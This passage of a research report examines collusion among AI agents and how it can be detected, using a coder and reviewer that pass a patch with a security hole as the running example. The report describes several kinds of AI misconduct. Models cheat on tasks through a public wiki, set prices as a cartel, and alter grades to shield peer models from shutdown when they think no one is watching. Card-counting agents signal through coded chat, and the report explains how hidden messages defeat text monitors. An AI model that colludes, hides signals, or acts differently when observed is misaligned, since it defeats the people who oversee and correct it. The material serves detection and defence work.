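Company A may also lack the context to interpret an alarm. Suppose a probe flags the function that lets anyone cancel a payment. The function might be harmless if another part of the billing program checks the caller's identity first, but company A sees that part only if the orchestrator or the coder's tools sent it. The firm has the whole program but would learn of the alarm only if company A chose to report it. The reply format that OpenAI documents for its agent teams does not include a probe's score. A provider might also hesitate to tell a customer that its own model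 seemed to have sabotaged the customer's code, particularly if most such alarms were false.

The table shows who has access to what in the bug-fixing system, assuming that the orchestrator forwards only what each model needs and that neither company shares anything beyond its normal replies.

| Part of the job | Deployer | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report and whole billing program | Yes | Only what the coder receives | Only what the reviewer receives |
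| Instruction to the coder | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coder's raw reasoning and activations | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer's comments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reviewer's raw reasoning and activations | No | No | Yes |
| Orchestrator's and tester's activations | Yes | No | No |
| Test results and final report | Yes | No | No |

The firm sees more of the job than any provider does, but only as text. Each provider can inspect its own model closely but knows little about what happened before or after that model's turn. If the firm bought the coder and the reviewer from the same provider, that provider would have access to both models' activations, but not to the orchestrator's or the tester's. Two models from one provider may well share blind spots, too.

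The division matters most when the evidence involves more than one model. Suppose the coder wrote the hole on purpose, and the reviewer recognised it and approved the patch anyway. Company A could find signs of intent in the coder but would not know that a reviewer had approved the result. Company B could find that its reviewer had noticed the hole, but not whether the coder had put it there deliberately. The firm would see a patch and a favourable review, just as it would if both models had made honest mistakes.

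## How component models come to collude

In the bug-fixing system, the coder wrote a patch that lets anyone cancel a payment, and the reviewer approved it. The two models may have colluded, meaning they coordinated toward an outcome the deployer did not intend. But this could have happened in at least four ways, one of which involves no coordination.

### Four explanations for one approved patch

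- In instructed collusion, someone tells the models to cooperate. For example, an attacker hides a note in the billing program's files that asks the coder to leave the hole and the reviewer to ignore it.
- In collusion from incentives, nobody asks the models to cooperate, but they gain by it and arrange it through messages. If the firm scores both models on how many patches it ships, the coder might add a comment asking for a quick approval, and the reviewer might oblige.
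- In tacit coordination, the models exchange no messages about it, and each adjusts to what it sees the other do. If both keep notes between jobs, the reviewer may gradually object less and the coder check its work less, which saves them both effort.
- In correlated error, the models do not respond to each other. Both have learned from similar training data that a cancellation function needs no identity check, so the coder leaves the check out and the reviewer doesn't notice.

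The firm can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time, in this order:

| What the firm does | What happens | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Removes every instruction to cooperate | The bad approvals stop | Instructed collusion |
| Also hides each model's messages and actions from the other | The bad approvals continue | Correlated error |
| Lets the models see each other's actions again, but no messages | The bad approvals return | Tacit coordination |
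| Restores the messages | The bad approvals return only now | Collusion through messages, probably from incentives |

The firm can test whether incentives are the cause by changing what the models gain from approved patches and seeing whether the pattern weakens. Tacit coordination usually depends on incentives too, so the firm can't use this test to distinguish it from collusion through messages.

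Real cases will be messier than the table. The firm can remove only the instructions it can see, so it can't remove those in encrypted messages between a provider's own agents or anything company A trained into the coder. A reviewer also has to see the patch to review it, so the firm needs a substitute for the second step.

Suppose the coder leaves a hole in 10% of its patches, and the reviewer misses 20% of the holes in a general test set. If their mistakes were independent, 2% of patches would ship with a hole. The firm audits its old patches and finds that 8% did, so the reviewer is missing 80% of this coder's holes. The firm then has a programmer rewrite the patches that shipped with holes, keeping each hole but changing the names, comments and layout, and submits them under a different author. If the reviewer still misses about 80%, it is probably bad at detecting these holes. If it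 now misses 20%, something in the coder's text or identity was affecting its reviews. That could be a secret signal, but it could also be a reassuring comment or a familiar style, so the firm would have to restore those features one at a time to find the cause.

### Copies of one model set prices

Pricing games are the most common way to study collusion between models, because economists can calculate competitive prices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a pricing game among several experiments with groups of Claude agents. Three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and sold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, known as Bertrand competition, each seller normally has a reason to undercut the others.

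When the agents had a private back-channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Even after Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents colluded by matching one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

The first version is collusion through messages, and the second looks like tacit coordination. But copies of one model might also arrive at the same price independently, by each doing the same calculation. Replacing the listings with random prices would help to distinguish this from coordination, since only agents that were following one another would follow the random prices. Anthropic does not report a control like this, or a comparison with a group of different models. The experiment therefore shows that copies of a model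 collude readily, but not that they do so because they are copies.

The same article has better evidence that copies behave alike. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to one another. Agents that had to share a job queue flooded it with requests without needing to conspire. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117.

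Similarity between agents can also undermine cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best over time by cooperating but each can gain in the short run by betraying the other, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and sabotaged one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. So copies of a model do not automatically side with each other, and their instructions seem to matter a great deal.

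Two of the experiments suggest how an honest reviewer could look complicit. In one, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other models only 17–36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Similarly, a reviewer that alone noticed the hole might not press the point. In the other experiment, an agent relied on four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. When that scout lied most often, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models fell to 62%. A dishonest coder might likewise deceive a reviewer that believes what it reads, without the reviewer colluding.

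### Changing what the models gain

Anthropic did not vary the payoffs in its pricing game, but Garra (2026) did in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, which tested three remedies on agents built from DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Making the agents pay expected damages for overcharging brought prices close to that level, and adding a competitor that priced at random pushed them below it.

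*Institutional AI* (2026) found a similar gap between rules and penalties. In each run, two firms choose how much to make of each of two products, and they can collude by taking one product each. A scale from 0 to 4 measures how far they divide the market compared with ordinary competition. Over 90 runs per condition, the average was 3.10 with no rules and 3.02 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt. When a program monitored the market and imposed fines and suspensions, the average fell to 1.82, and the share of runs at the highest level fell from 50% to 6%.

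Both results fit collusion from incentives better than correlated error, because raising the fines wouldn't shrink a blind spot. They also suggest that adding "do not collude" to the reviewer's prompt would do little for the firm. Considering what the firm rewards the reviewer for would probably help more, although reviewing code is very different from setting prices.

### Agents trade answers on a public wiki

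Collusion has also happened outside planned experiments. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes about 18,000 posts by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Von Arx works at the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. The agents had a timed task, usually a series of five questions, that required looking up information on the web. Their developers intended them to read websites but not to write on them.

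The agents first posted on a nearly abandoned German-language wiki on 24 May, starting with lists of useful links. On 16 June the number of posts jumped, and the agents began to message one another directly. They asked for answers, pooled their results and used one another's work to cheat on the task. On 21 June, the wiki received its first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The agents abruptly stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits in early July. Von Arx and colleagues think OpenAI probably intervened.

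OpenAI did not disclose any of this at the time. Its final report on a separate incident in July, when about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, came out in late August and does not explicitly mention the wiki. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI tried to play the matter down once the researchers had published. Mowshowitz agrees that the posts show no capabilities beyond those in later incidents, but thinks the law should require companies to disclose such events. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers soon found similar activity elsewhere.

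This looks like collusion from incentives. Nobody seems to have told the agents to cooperate, but they communicated through messages, and other agents' answers helped them succeed. The evidence for the motive is indirect because Von Arx and colleagues could read the agents' posts but not their private reasoning, and they do not know whether the task was part of training or testing. Some agents may have shared answers only because another agent asked them to in a post, which would be closer to instructed collusion.

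The incident is evidence against relying on a single provider's visibility. The agents were writing readable text on a public website, and if they were OpenAI's, the company also had access to every agent's reasoning and activations. Yet four weeks passed between the first post and the first visit that the researchers could trace to OpenAI.

### Messages that a text monitor cannot find

The agents on the wiki made no effort to disguise their meaning. In principle they could have, because a message can carry hidden content without looking unusual in any way. The study of such messages is called steganography, and Christian Cachin proposed a standard way to measure their secrecy in 1998. Let P(m) be the probability that an ordinary sender would write message m in a given situation, and Q(m) the probability that a sender with something to hide would write it. The gap between them is the KL divergence,

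D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log(P(m)/Q(m)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. If D is zero, every message is exactly as likely from one sender as from the other.

In theory, D can be zero while the message still carries information to its intended reader. For this to happen, the two parties must share a secret, the sender must be able to reproduce the ordinary distribution exactly, and ordinary messages must vary enough to leave room for hidden content. A patch with a page of explanation leaves plenty of room, while a one-word reply leaves almost none. The coder might need only one bit to tell the reviewer to let a patch through.

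Without the secret, a detector that reads only text then has an AUROC of 0.5, however capable it is and however many messages it collects. The same is true of a reader model and of a probe on the orchestrator that forwards the message, because both models' activations depend on the same text. If the disguise is slightly imperfect, collecting more messages helps. If D is 0.0002 (using natural logarithms), no detector can have an AUROC above about 0.51 on one message. But D adds up over independent messages, so it would reach 2 over 10,000 of them, which may be enough for reliable detection.

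The result does not show that current models can do this unprompted, and it is hard for a model to hide a message while perfectly imitating its own ordinary writing. The result also covers only the text. The coder's activations may still differ when it is hiding a message, and the reviewer's may differ when it finds one, so access to both models' activations would be useful. The rewriting test could also still work, because the message has no effect unless it changes the reviewer's behaviour. If the firm rewrites the patches thoroughly enough, it may destroy a signal it could never have detected, and the reviewer's miss rate would then fall.

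Text can also mislead a monitor even when the models hide nothing. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices in two-firm markets and eight of them in three-firm markets, with copies of the same model in each market. They compared the agents' written reasoning with what drove their prices. GPT-5 described most accurately which competitors it was responding to, yet it still kept prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, described its responses to competitors less accurately but openly stated that it intended to cooperate.

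Lee and Park seem right to conclude that reading a model's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard. In their subtitle they go further, claiming that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion, but a person who read Claude's reasoning could have detected it. The finding is better described as a warning that a model can collude while reasoning honestly, so a monitor that looks only for dishonesty will miss the collusion. They recommend auditing the prices themselves and testing how agents respond to hypothetical moves by competitors, though an agent that recognises the test may change its behaviour.

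### Models from different companies

One precaution is to use models from different companies for the coder and the reviewer. Models with less training in common should share fewer mistakes and be worse at predicting each other. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested this idea in a market with four firms, using cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The agents could not send messages but could see everyone's prices for the previous 20 rounds. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds.

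Each unit cost 1 to make. The competitive price was 1.33, and a monopoly would have charged 2.05. At the monopoly price there was a strong temptation to cheat: a firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed put would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round and reduce theirs to 0.08. Lee measured collusion as

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the firms' average profit over the last 50 rounds, πN is their profit under competition and πM is their profit under monopoly. Competition therefore scores 0 and a perfect cartel scores 1.

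When all four firms used the same model, Claude scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72, DeepSeek 0.24 and GPT −0.15. GPT's score was low because its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, not because it competed. The table shows the mixed markets, in which either two firms used one model and two used another, or all four used different models.

| Models in the market | Collusion score | Average score of the same models in unmixed markets |
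|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Overall, mixed markets scored 0.31 and unmixed ones 0.40, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude together colluded more than either did alone. Only the market with all four models was significantly less collusive than its unmixed counterparts, and after correction for multiple comparisons, that result held on only one of Lee's two statistical tests. With 20 games per combination, the individual rows are fairly uncertain.

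Lee attributes the pattern to particular models. Gemini started at the highest price and stopped adjusting while prices were still high, so its partners tended to settle at a high price too. It didn't profit much from this, because the others priced slightly below it. GPT kept changing its price, and only 11 of the 100 games that included it settled on stable prices, compared with 102 of the other 120. A deployer would therefore have to test two models together to learn whether they will collude, since this can't be inferred from their separate scores or from the fact that they come from different companies.

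Some of what Lee calls collusion may be closer to correlated error. Every Gemini firm opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, before seeing any competitor's price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini games, the price then stayed at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half what it would have earned by competing. The agents described this as a stable cooperative arrangement, but it started with four copies of the same model choosing the same bad price. Retaliation, which holds many cartels together, seems to have played only a small part. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude firms responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five.

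The two-product game in *Institutional AI* also suggests that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion. Without rules, pairs of the same model averaged 2.98 on the paper's collusion scale, and pairs from different companies averaged 3.22. The models came from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, found that some differences between agents weaken collusion considerably. Two patient agents based on DeepSeek-R1 raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent pursued only short-term profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm reduced it to between 2% and 8%. But pairing a larger model with a smaller one left it at 21%, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The agents' objectives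 and access to information mattered more than their size, and a deployer can control both without changing supplier.

Pricing agents all have the same job, whereas a reviewer is supposed to criticise the coder. The closest experiments to that relationship are in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*. All the models evaluated, from six companies, protected other models in some way without being asked to, for example by introducing errors into their reports. In some tests, a model graded a second model's work, and a low grade would lead to the second model's shutdown. According to Fortune (2026), some models appeared to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching and to alter the scores when they thought humans were not. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents they read during the task.

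If the reviewer knows that rejected patches could lead the firm to replace the coder, it may have a reason to be lenient, whichever company made it. The firm can remove that reason by leaving the coder's name and record out of what it forwards. Models also differ in their tendency to collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in simulated auctions. It also found more collusion when sellers could message each other, so limiting what the coder can say to the reviewer may help too.

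Using models from different companies should help more with correlated error, which is probably the more common problem in ordinary software work, but the protection is still only partial. The three models that Ashuach and colleagues compared, each from a different company, were right or wrong together on at least three quarters of questions. Some of that agreement is chance, since two independent models that are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of questions. The rest suggests that models from different companies still have many of the same weaknesses.

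When the coder and the reviewer come from different companies, no single provider can compare their activations. But two models from one company might settle on a private convention more easily because they have learned so much in common, and an orchestrator that favours models related to it could assemble such a pair without the firm intending it. For the billing program, a reviewer from another company still seems the better choice, because the firm has no assurance that company A would look at both sets of activations or report what it found. The firm should choose that reviewer by testing it on holes that this coder has left. It should then give the reviewer the patch without the coder's explanation, and reward it for the faults it finds.

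## Detecting collusion from the activations of several agents

When the coder and the reviewer come from different companies, no provider has both models' activations. But researchers who build collusion detectors usually assume that one monitor can read the activations of every model in the system. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) developed a detailed theory of such a monitor in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. They call their framework HELIOS and their set of test environments NARCBench.

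### A group of unknown size

A probe scores one model, but collusion involves a group. Any two or more of the models could be colluding, so the monitor has to draw one conclusion from all the scores together. The four models in the bug-fixing system could form 11 such groups: six pairs, four groups of three and the full set. With n models there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups, or 247 for eight models and more than a million for twenty.

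HELIOS works in three steps:

1. One probe per agent turns that agent's activations into a score. If z is the standardised list of activations and d is the direction that best separates colluders from honest agents in the training data, the score is s = z · d.
2. A formula combines the agents' scores, or in some versions their full activations, into one number, the group statistic.
3. The monitor reports collusion if the statistic exceeds a threshold, which determines how often honest groups set off false alarms.

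Most of the theory concerns how to combine the scores. If the monitor knew who would collude and how far their scores would rise, the most sensitive test would be the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed scores are with and without that collusion. Since the monitor knows neither, HELIOS uses the generalised likelihood ratio, which compares the best-fitting explanation of each kind:

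Λ = max p(scores | some group G colludes) / max p(scores | nobody colludes).

The upper maximum runs over every possible group and every possible rise in the scores. Both maxima also run over any other unknown quantities, such as the average score of an honest agent.

Rose and colleagues derive two simple statistics from this ratio, assuming that the agents' scores are independent and normally distributed with a known standard deviation σ. The first, Peak Suspicion, is the highest score in the group. It follows from the ratio if only one colluder's score rises and the monitor knows the honest average.

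Deception Split follows if every colluder's score rises by the same unknown amount and the honest average is unknown too. Let k be the number of colluders among n agents, and let D be the average score inside the suspected group minus the average outside it. If D is positive, then

log Λ = k(n − k)D² / (2nσ²).

For any group size k, the best-fitting group consists of the k agents with the highest scores, so the monitor doesn't have to check every group.

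Suppose σ is 1 and the probes give the coder 2.3, the reviewer 1.7, the orchestrator 0.2 and the tester −0.2. Peak Suspicion is 2.3. For the coder and the reviewer as a pair, D is 2.0 and log Λ is 2, so the best collusion explanation makes the scores about 7.4 times as probable as the best honest one. Adding the orchestrator to the group lowers D to 1.6 and log Λ to 0.96, so the monitor would suspect only the pair. (It could never suspect all four this way, because there would be nobody left to compare them with.)

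Rose and colleagues gave Deception Split the true number of colluders in their experiments. They provide a formula for when the number is unknown but leave testing it to future work. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested a related statistic that doesn't require this number. It adds up the evidence from every agent whose score looks more like a colluder's than an honest agent's. In simulated committees of three to eight agents, it caught 85% of collusion attempts at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest runs. Using only the highest agent score caught 86%. Searching over groups therefore didn't improve detection there, although it also produced a list of suspects. The probes mostly detected the instruction to collude, which probably made each colluder easy to spot individually.

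Rose and colleagues also tried three statistics that they did not derive from the ratio:

- Asymmetry Probe is a classifier trained on four summaries of the scores: their variance, range and mean, and the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation lines up the agents' full activations from the highest-scoring agent to the lowest, compresses the result and trains a classifier on it.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity between every pair of agents' activations.

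### Why no one statistic is best

Rose and colleagues point out that the best test depends on how the colluders behave. No test is known to be best in every case. The monitor should look at each agent's highest score over time if the agents collude rarely but leave a strong trace, and add the scores up if they collude nearly all the time and leave a faint one.

The same problem arises when the monitor combines scores across agents. *On combinatorial testing problems* (2009), a statistics paper, analyses a test that sums all the values and a test that searches for the most suspicious subset. The table below is this report's own illustration of how much the choice can matter. It assumes four agents with independent, normally distributed scores, a standard deviation of 1, and a 1% false alarm rate for each test. The total rise in the scores is the same in every row.

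| How the colluders' scores rise | Caught by the sum of the scores | Caught by the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's score rises by 4 | 37% | 88% |
| Two agents' scores rise by 2 each | 37% | 38% |
| All four agents' scores rise by 1 each | 37% | 13% |

The sum of the agents' scores doesn't depend on how the rise is spread among them, but the highest score detects collusion very well when one agent's score rises a lot and badly when every agent's score rises slightly.

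The generalised likelihood ratio isn't always a safe default either. *Detection of correlations* (2011) finds it suboptimal in some important cases where the values in a hidden subset move together but are no higher than the rest. Colluding models might leave a similar trace if they were processing the same secret plan, and Activation Alignment is meant to detect roughly this kind of signal.

### Committees, code reviews and card counters

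NARCBench has three parts. The first, Core, provides the training data and contains 50 scenarios from 17 fields, in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options. In one scenario, the committee decides which of two patients gets a liver. Two of the agents receive secret instructions to favour the patient with the worse prognosis, because the hospital's largest benefactor has asked for it. The two agree on a strategy in a private channel, and then all four agents discuss the case in public for three rounds and vote.

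Rose and colleagues ran every scenario once with colluders and once without. They kept a collusion run only if both colluders voted for their assigned option and their messages showed coordination, which left 36 of the 50 collusion runs. The probe is a linear classifier trained to separate the two colluders from the two honest agents in these runs, using activations from the middle layers at the last token of each public message.

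The second part, Transfer, tests whether the same probe works on other kinds of group work. It covers six families of tasks: code review, software deployment, stock recommendations, a shared knowledge base, a research report and a news article. Each family has six scenarios, and each scenario is again run with and without colluders, for 72 runs in total.

The code review family closely resembles the bug-fixing example. One agent submits code with a hidden security hole, and a second agent writes a review that mentions only cosmetic issues such as naming and missing documentation. Two honest reviewers then comment. They nearly always found the hole, but Rose and colleagues still counted these runs as collusion because the monitor is meant to detect the attempt. In the deployment family, the agent that writes the code colludes with the agent that writes the tests, which avoid the flawed part.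 The honest agents caught the flaw in about two thirds of those runs.

The third part, Stego, consists of 20 blackjack games, each played with and without colluders. One colluder tracks the cards and signals through casual conversation when the odds are good. The other uses the signal to decide how much to bet. The pair invents a new code before each game. In one game, a question meant that the second player should sit out, a plain factual remark meant a bet of $50, and an enthusiastic one meant $250. In another, a complaint about the weather meant the odds were bad.

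The codes worked moderately well. The correlation between the second colluder's bets and the card count averaged 0.42, compared with about zero for everyone else at the table. It ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 across games, but Rose and colleagues checked the games with poor results and found that the pair was still trying to use the code.

### What the probes detected

The experiments used four open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and GPT-OSS-20B. All the agents in a run were copies of the same model, and each model had its own probe, trained only on Core. Every model's probe reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Core scenarios it had not seen. The table gives the range across the five statistics on the other two parts.

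| Model | Transfer, worst statistic | Transfer, best statistic | Stego, worst statistic | Stego, best statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.48 (Activation Alignment) | 0.88 (Deception Split) | 0.99 (Deception Split) | 1.00 (four tied) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 (Activation Alignment) | 0.93 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.99 (Deception Split) | 1.00 (four tied) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.58 (Activation Alignment) | 0.86 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.76 (Activation Alignment) | 1.00 (Sorted Concatenation) |
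| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 (Peak Suspicion) | 0.72 (Activation Alignment) | 0.40 (Deception Split) | 0.99 (Activation Alignment) |

The best statistic on Stego therefore scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on every model. That is impressive for a probe trained on committee meetings, but a deployer has to choose a statistic before knowing which one will turn out best. On GPT-OSS-20B, a firm that chose Deception Split would have done worse than guessing. Activation Alignment was the worst choice on Transfer for three models and the best for the fourth. (The GPT-OSS-20B results on Transfer cover only three of the six families, because the model refused to collude in the others or its attempts failed the researchers' checks.)

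Results also varied between the two families that most resemble the bug-fixing system. With Qwen3-32B, the four statistics that use probe scores scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on code review. On software deployment, the best of them scored 0.73, and Peak Suspicion fell to 0.32. Each figure comes from at most six collusion runs, so the exact values are unreliable, but a firm can't assume that a probe that works on one coding task will work on another.

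The results on Transfer look weaker still when false alarms are limited to 1%. With Llama-3.1-70B, the best statistic caught only 38% of collusion runs at that limit. That figure is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm is a rate of nearly 3%. On Stego, Activation Alignment caught every collusion run at the same nominal limit, though there were only 20 honest games.

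Collusion on Transfer was harder to detect in larger groups. When Rose and colleagues put two colluders among eight Qwen agents instead of four, the AUROC of Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to 0.51 and that of Deception Split from 0.88 to 0.58. Sorted Concatenation held up best, at 0.64. One likely reason is that with more honest agents, one of them is more likely to score high by chance. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (2026) uses the standard result that the highest of n honest scores grows roughly as √(2 log n), in standard deviations. On Stego, the AUROC of every statistic stayed above 0.99 with eight agents.

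Rose and colleagues suggest collecting evidence over many interactions. In the simplest version, the monitor multiplies the likelihood ratios from successive jobs. If nobody is colluding and the monitor's model of honest scores is right, Ville's inequality guarantees that the product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. The monitor can therefore check the product after every job and stop as soon as it reaches 100, without extra false alarms from the repeated checks. HELIOS includes a method for converting other statistics to this form, but Rose and colleagues have not yet tested it at scale.

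### What a text monitor can do at the same table

The probes' success on Stego would matter less if a model could catch the card counters from the conversation alone. Rose and colleagues tested this with two text monitors, and the results depended heavily on the information the monitor had in advance.

| Text monitor | Information given | Collusion runs caught (of 20) | False alarms (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
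| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the card-counting threat | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and examples of card counting | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from Core | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the card-counting threat | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from Core | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |

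The fairest comparison with the probes is Claude given examples from Core, since the probes were also trained on Core. Claude caught 11 of the 20 collusion runs with no false alarms. The probes did better on three of the four models with nearly any statistic, and they didn't require a much stronger model to do the reading.

But Claude's perfect score in the last row shows that the evidence was in the text. The card counters' messages were not hidden in Cachin's strict sense, where no reader without the secret could do better than chance. The bets may have helped to expose them, because players end their messages with the amount they are betting. Honest players were told to bet between $15 and $75, whereas one pair's code called for bets of $0 or $250. A deployer who knows what kind of collusion to expect may therefore do well with a good text monitor. Probes have the advantage when the deployer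 doesn't know, provided the deployer has access to the colluders' activations.

### Collusion that nobody asked for

The colluders in NARCBench all had instructions to collude. To test whether the probes also detect collusion that arises without instructions, Rose and colleagues used an environment developed by Shi and colleagues, in which two agents accept or reject each other's work. A software bug limits the length of their messages, so neither agent can send the other enough information to check the work properly, but they sometimes accept it anyway.

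In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent did this. Probes trained on Core with the same model, Qwen3-32B, transferred only partly. Sorted Concatenation had an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, but the other three statistics were between 0.49 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing.

An agent described the coordination in only 2 of the 229 rounds, in its stated reasons or later reflections. This is the paper's strongest argument for looking beyond text, but it isn't clear that the other 227 rounds were collusion. An agent that approves work it can't check may just have poor judgment, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this from collusion. If the approvals were only careless, there was no coordination to describe, and a collusion probe should not have flagged them.

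Mohsin and Rahman came to nearly the opposite conclusion about text. They applied their own probe to episodes released by Shi and colleagues, and it performed at chance (0.50). A classifier based on word counts reached 0.89, because the agents discussed the collusion openly in their channel. The two teams seem to have used different runs and looked at different parts of the text, so both findings may be correct, but neither team found a probe that reliably detects unprompted collusion.

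A second experiment by Rose and colleagues imitated the incident in which OpenAI's agents shared answers on a message board. Only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs with GPT-OSS-120B, too few to support a conclusion. AUROCs ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. The researchers used the probe from Qwen3-32B and truncated its weight vector to fit GPT-OSS-120B's smaller activations. A probe's weights fit only one model, so it's hard to know what this one was measuring. Rose and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

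### AcMAS

A different approach is to learn what an agent's activations normally look like and flag any large departure. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces a detector based on this idea, called AcMAS. It looks for agents that an attacker has compromised, whether or not they are working together. In one of the attacks, an agent's memory contains false notes that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March, and the agent then tries to convince the others of that date.

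AcMAS first records activations from honest jobs, usually 100 of them. It takes the final layer's activations h at the last token of each response, scales each list to length 1 and averages them. The average, μ, is called the normal centroid. The score of a new response is its cosine distance from the centroid,

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

and AcMAS flags the agent if δ is above 0.12. That corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees between the response's activations and the centroid. In systems where the agents work in rounds, AcMAS also updates the centroid after each round, using the agents that it did not flag.

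Xu and colleagues measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged agents that really are compromised) with recall (the share of compromised agents that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table compares AcMAS with G-Safeguard, a detector that analyses the network of messages between agents. All the agents were copies of GPT-OSS-20B.

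| Attack | AcMAS, agents work in rounds | G-Safeguard, agents work in rounds | AcMAS, agents work at their own pace | G-Safeguard, agents work at their own pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text in the prompt | 0.95 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.94 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Altered results from a tool | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| False notes in memory | 0.94–0.95 | 0.70–0.72 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.42–0.43 |

These are strong results, and AcMAS was similarly accurate with three other models and in groups of up to 80 agents. But it also flagged 4–7% of honest agents. If AcMAS wrongly flags each honest agent 5% of the time, independently, about 19% of jobs run by four honest agents will set off at least one false alarm. A firm that expects sabotage to be rare would need a much higher threshold, and Xu and colleagues don't report how many attacks AcMAS would catch at that threshold.

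The centroid also depends on the kind of work. When Xu and colleagues built it from commonsense questions and then tested it on agents that use tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent, and F1 fell to 0.49. Adding 100 honest examples of the new work made no difference, but adding 200 raised F1 to 0.86, and adding 300 raised it to 0.92. Discarding the old examples and building the centroid from new ones alone takes only 50 to 100 examples.

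A more basic limitation is that AcMAS compares a model with its own past. If an attacker compromises the coder on Tuesday, the coder's activations may move away from the centroid recorded on Monday. But if company A's coder has had a secret goal since its training, the "normal" examples come from a model that already had the goal, so there may be nothing unusual to detect.

AcMAS can also try to repair a compromised agent. It moves the agent's activations toward the centroid, h′ = h + λ(μ − h), and has the agent write its response again. The weight λ rises from 0 at a distance of 0.12 to 1 at 0.35. This repair reduced the attacks' success rate from 85–91% to 2–5%. It requires the ability to change activations as well as read them.

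### When some of the models are closed

Neither HELIOS nor AcMAS has been tested on a group that mixes different models, and neither paper reports testing the monitor without some agents' activations. Rose and colleagues assume white-box access to every agent, which they note holds for a company that runs all its own agents or a provider that monitors its own models. Xu and colleagues state that all the agents in each of their systems shared one model, and they leave mixed systems to future work. Mohsin and Rahman also list the need for every agent's internals as a limitation, because it rules out systems built on closed models.

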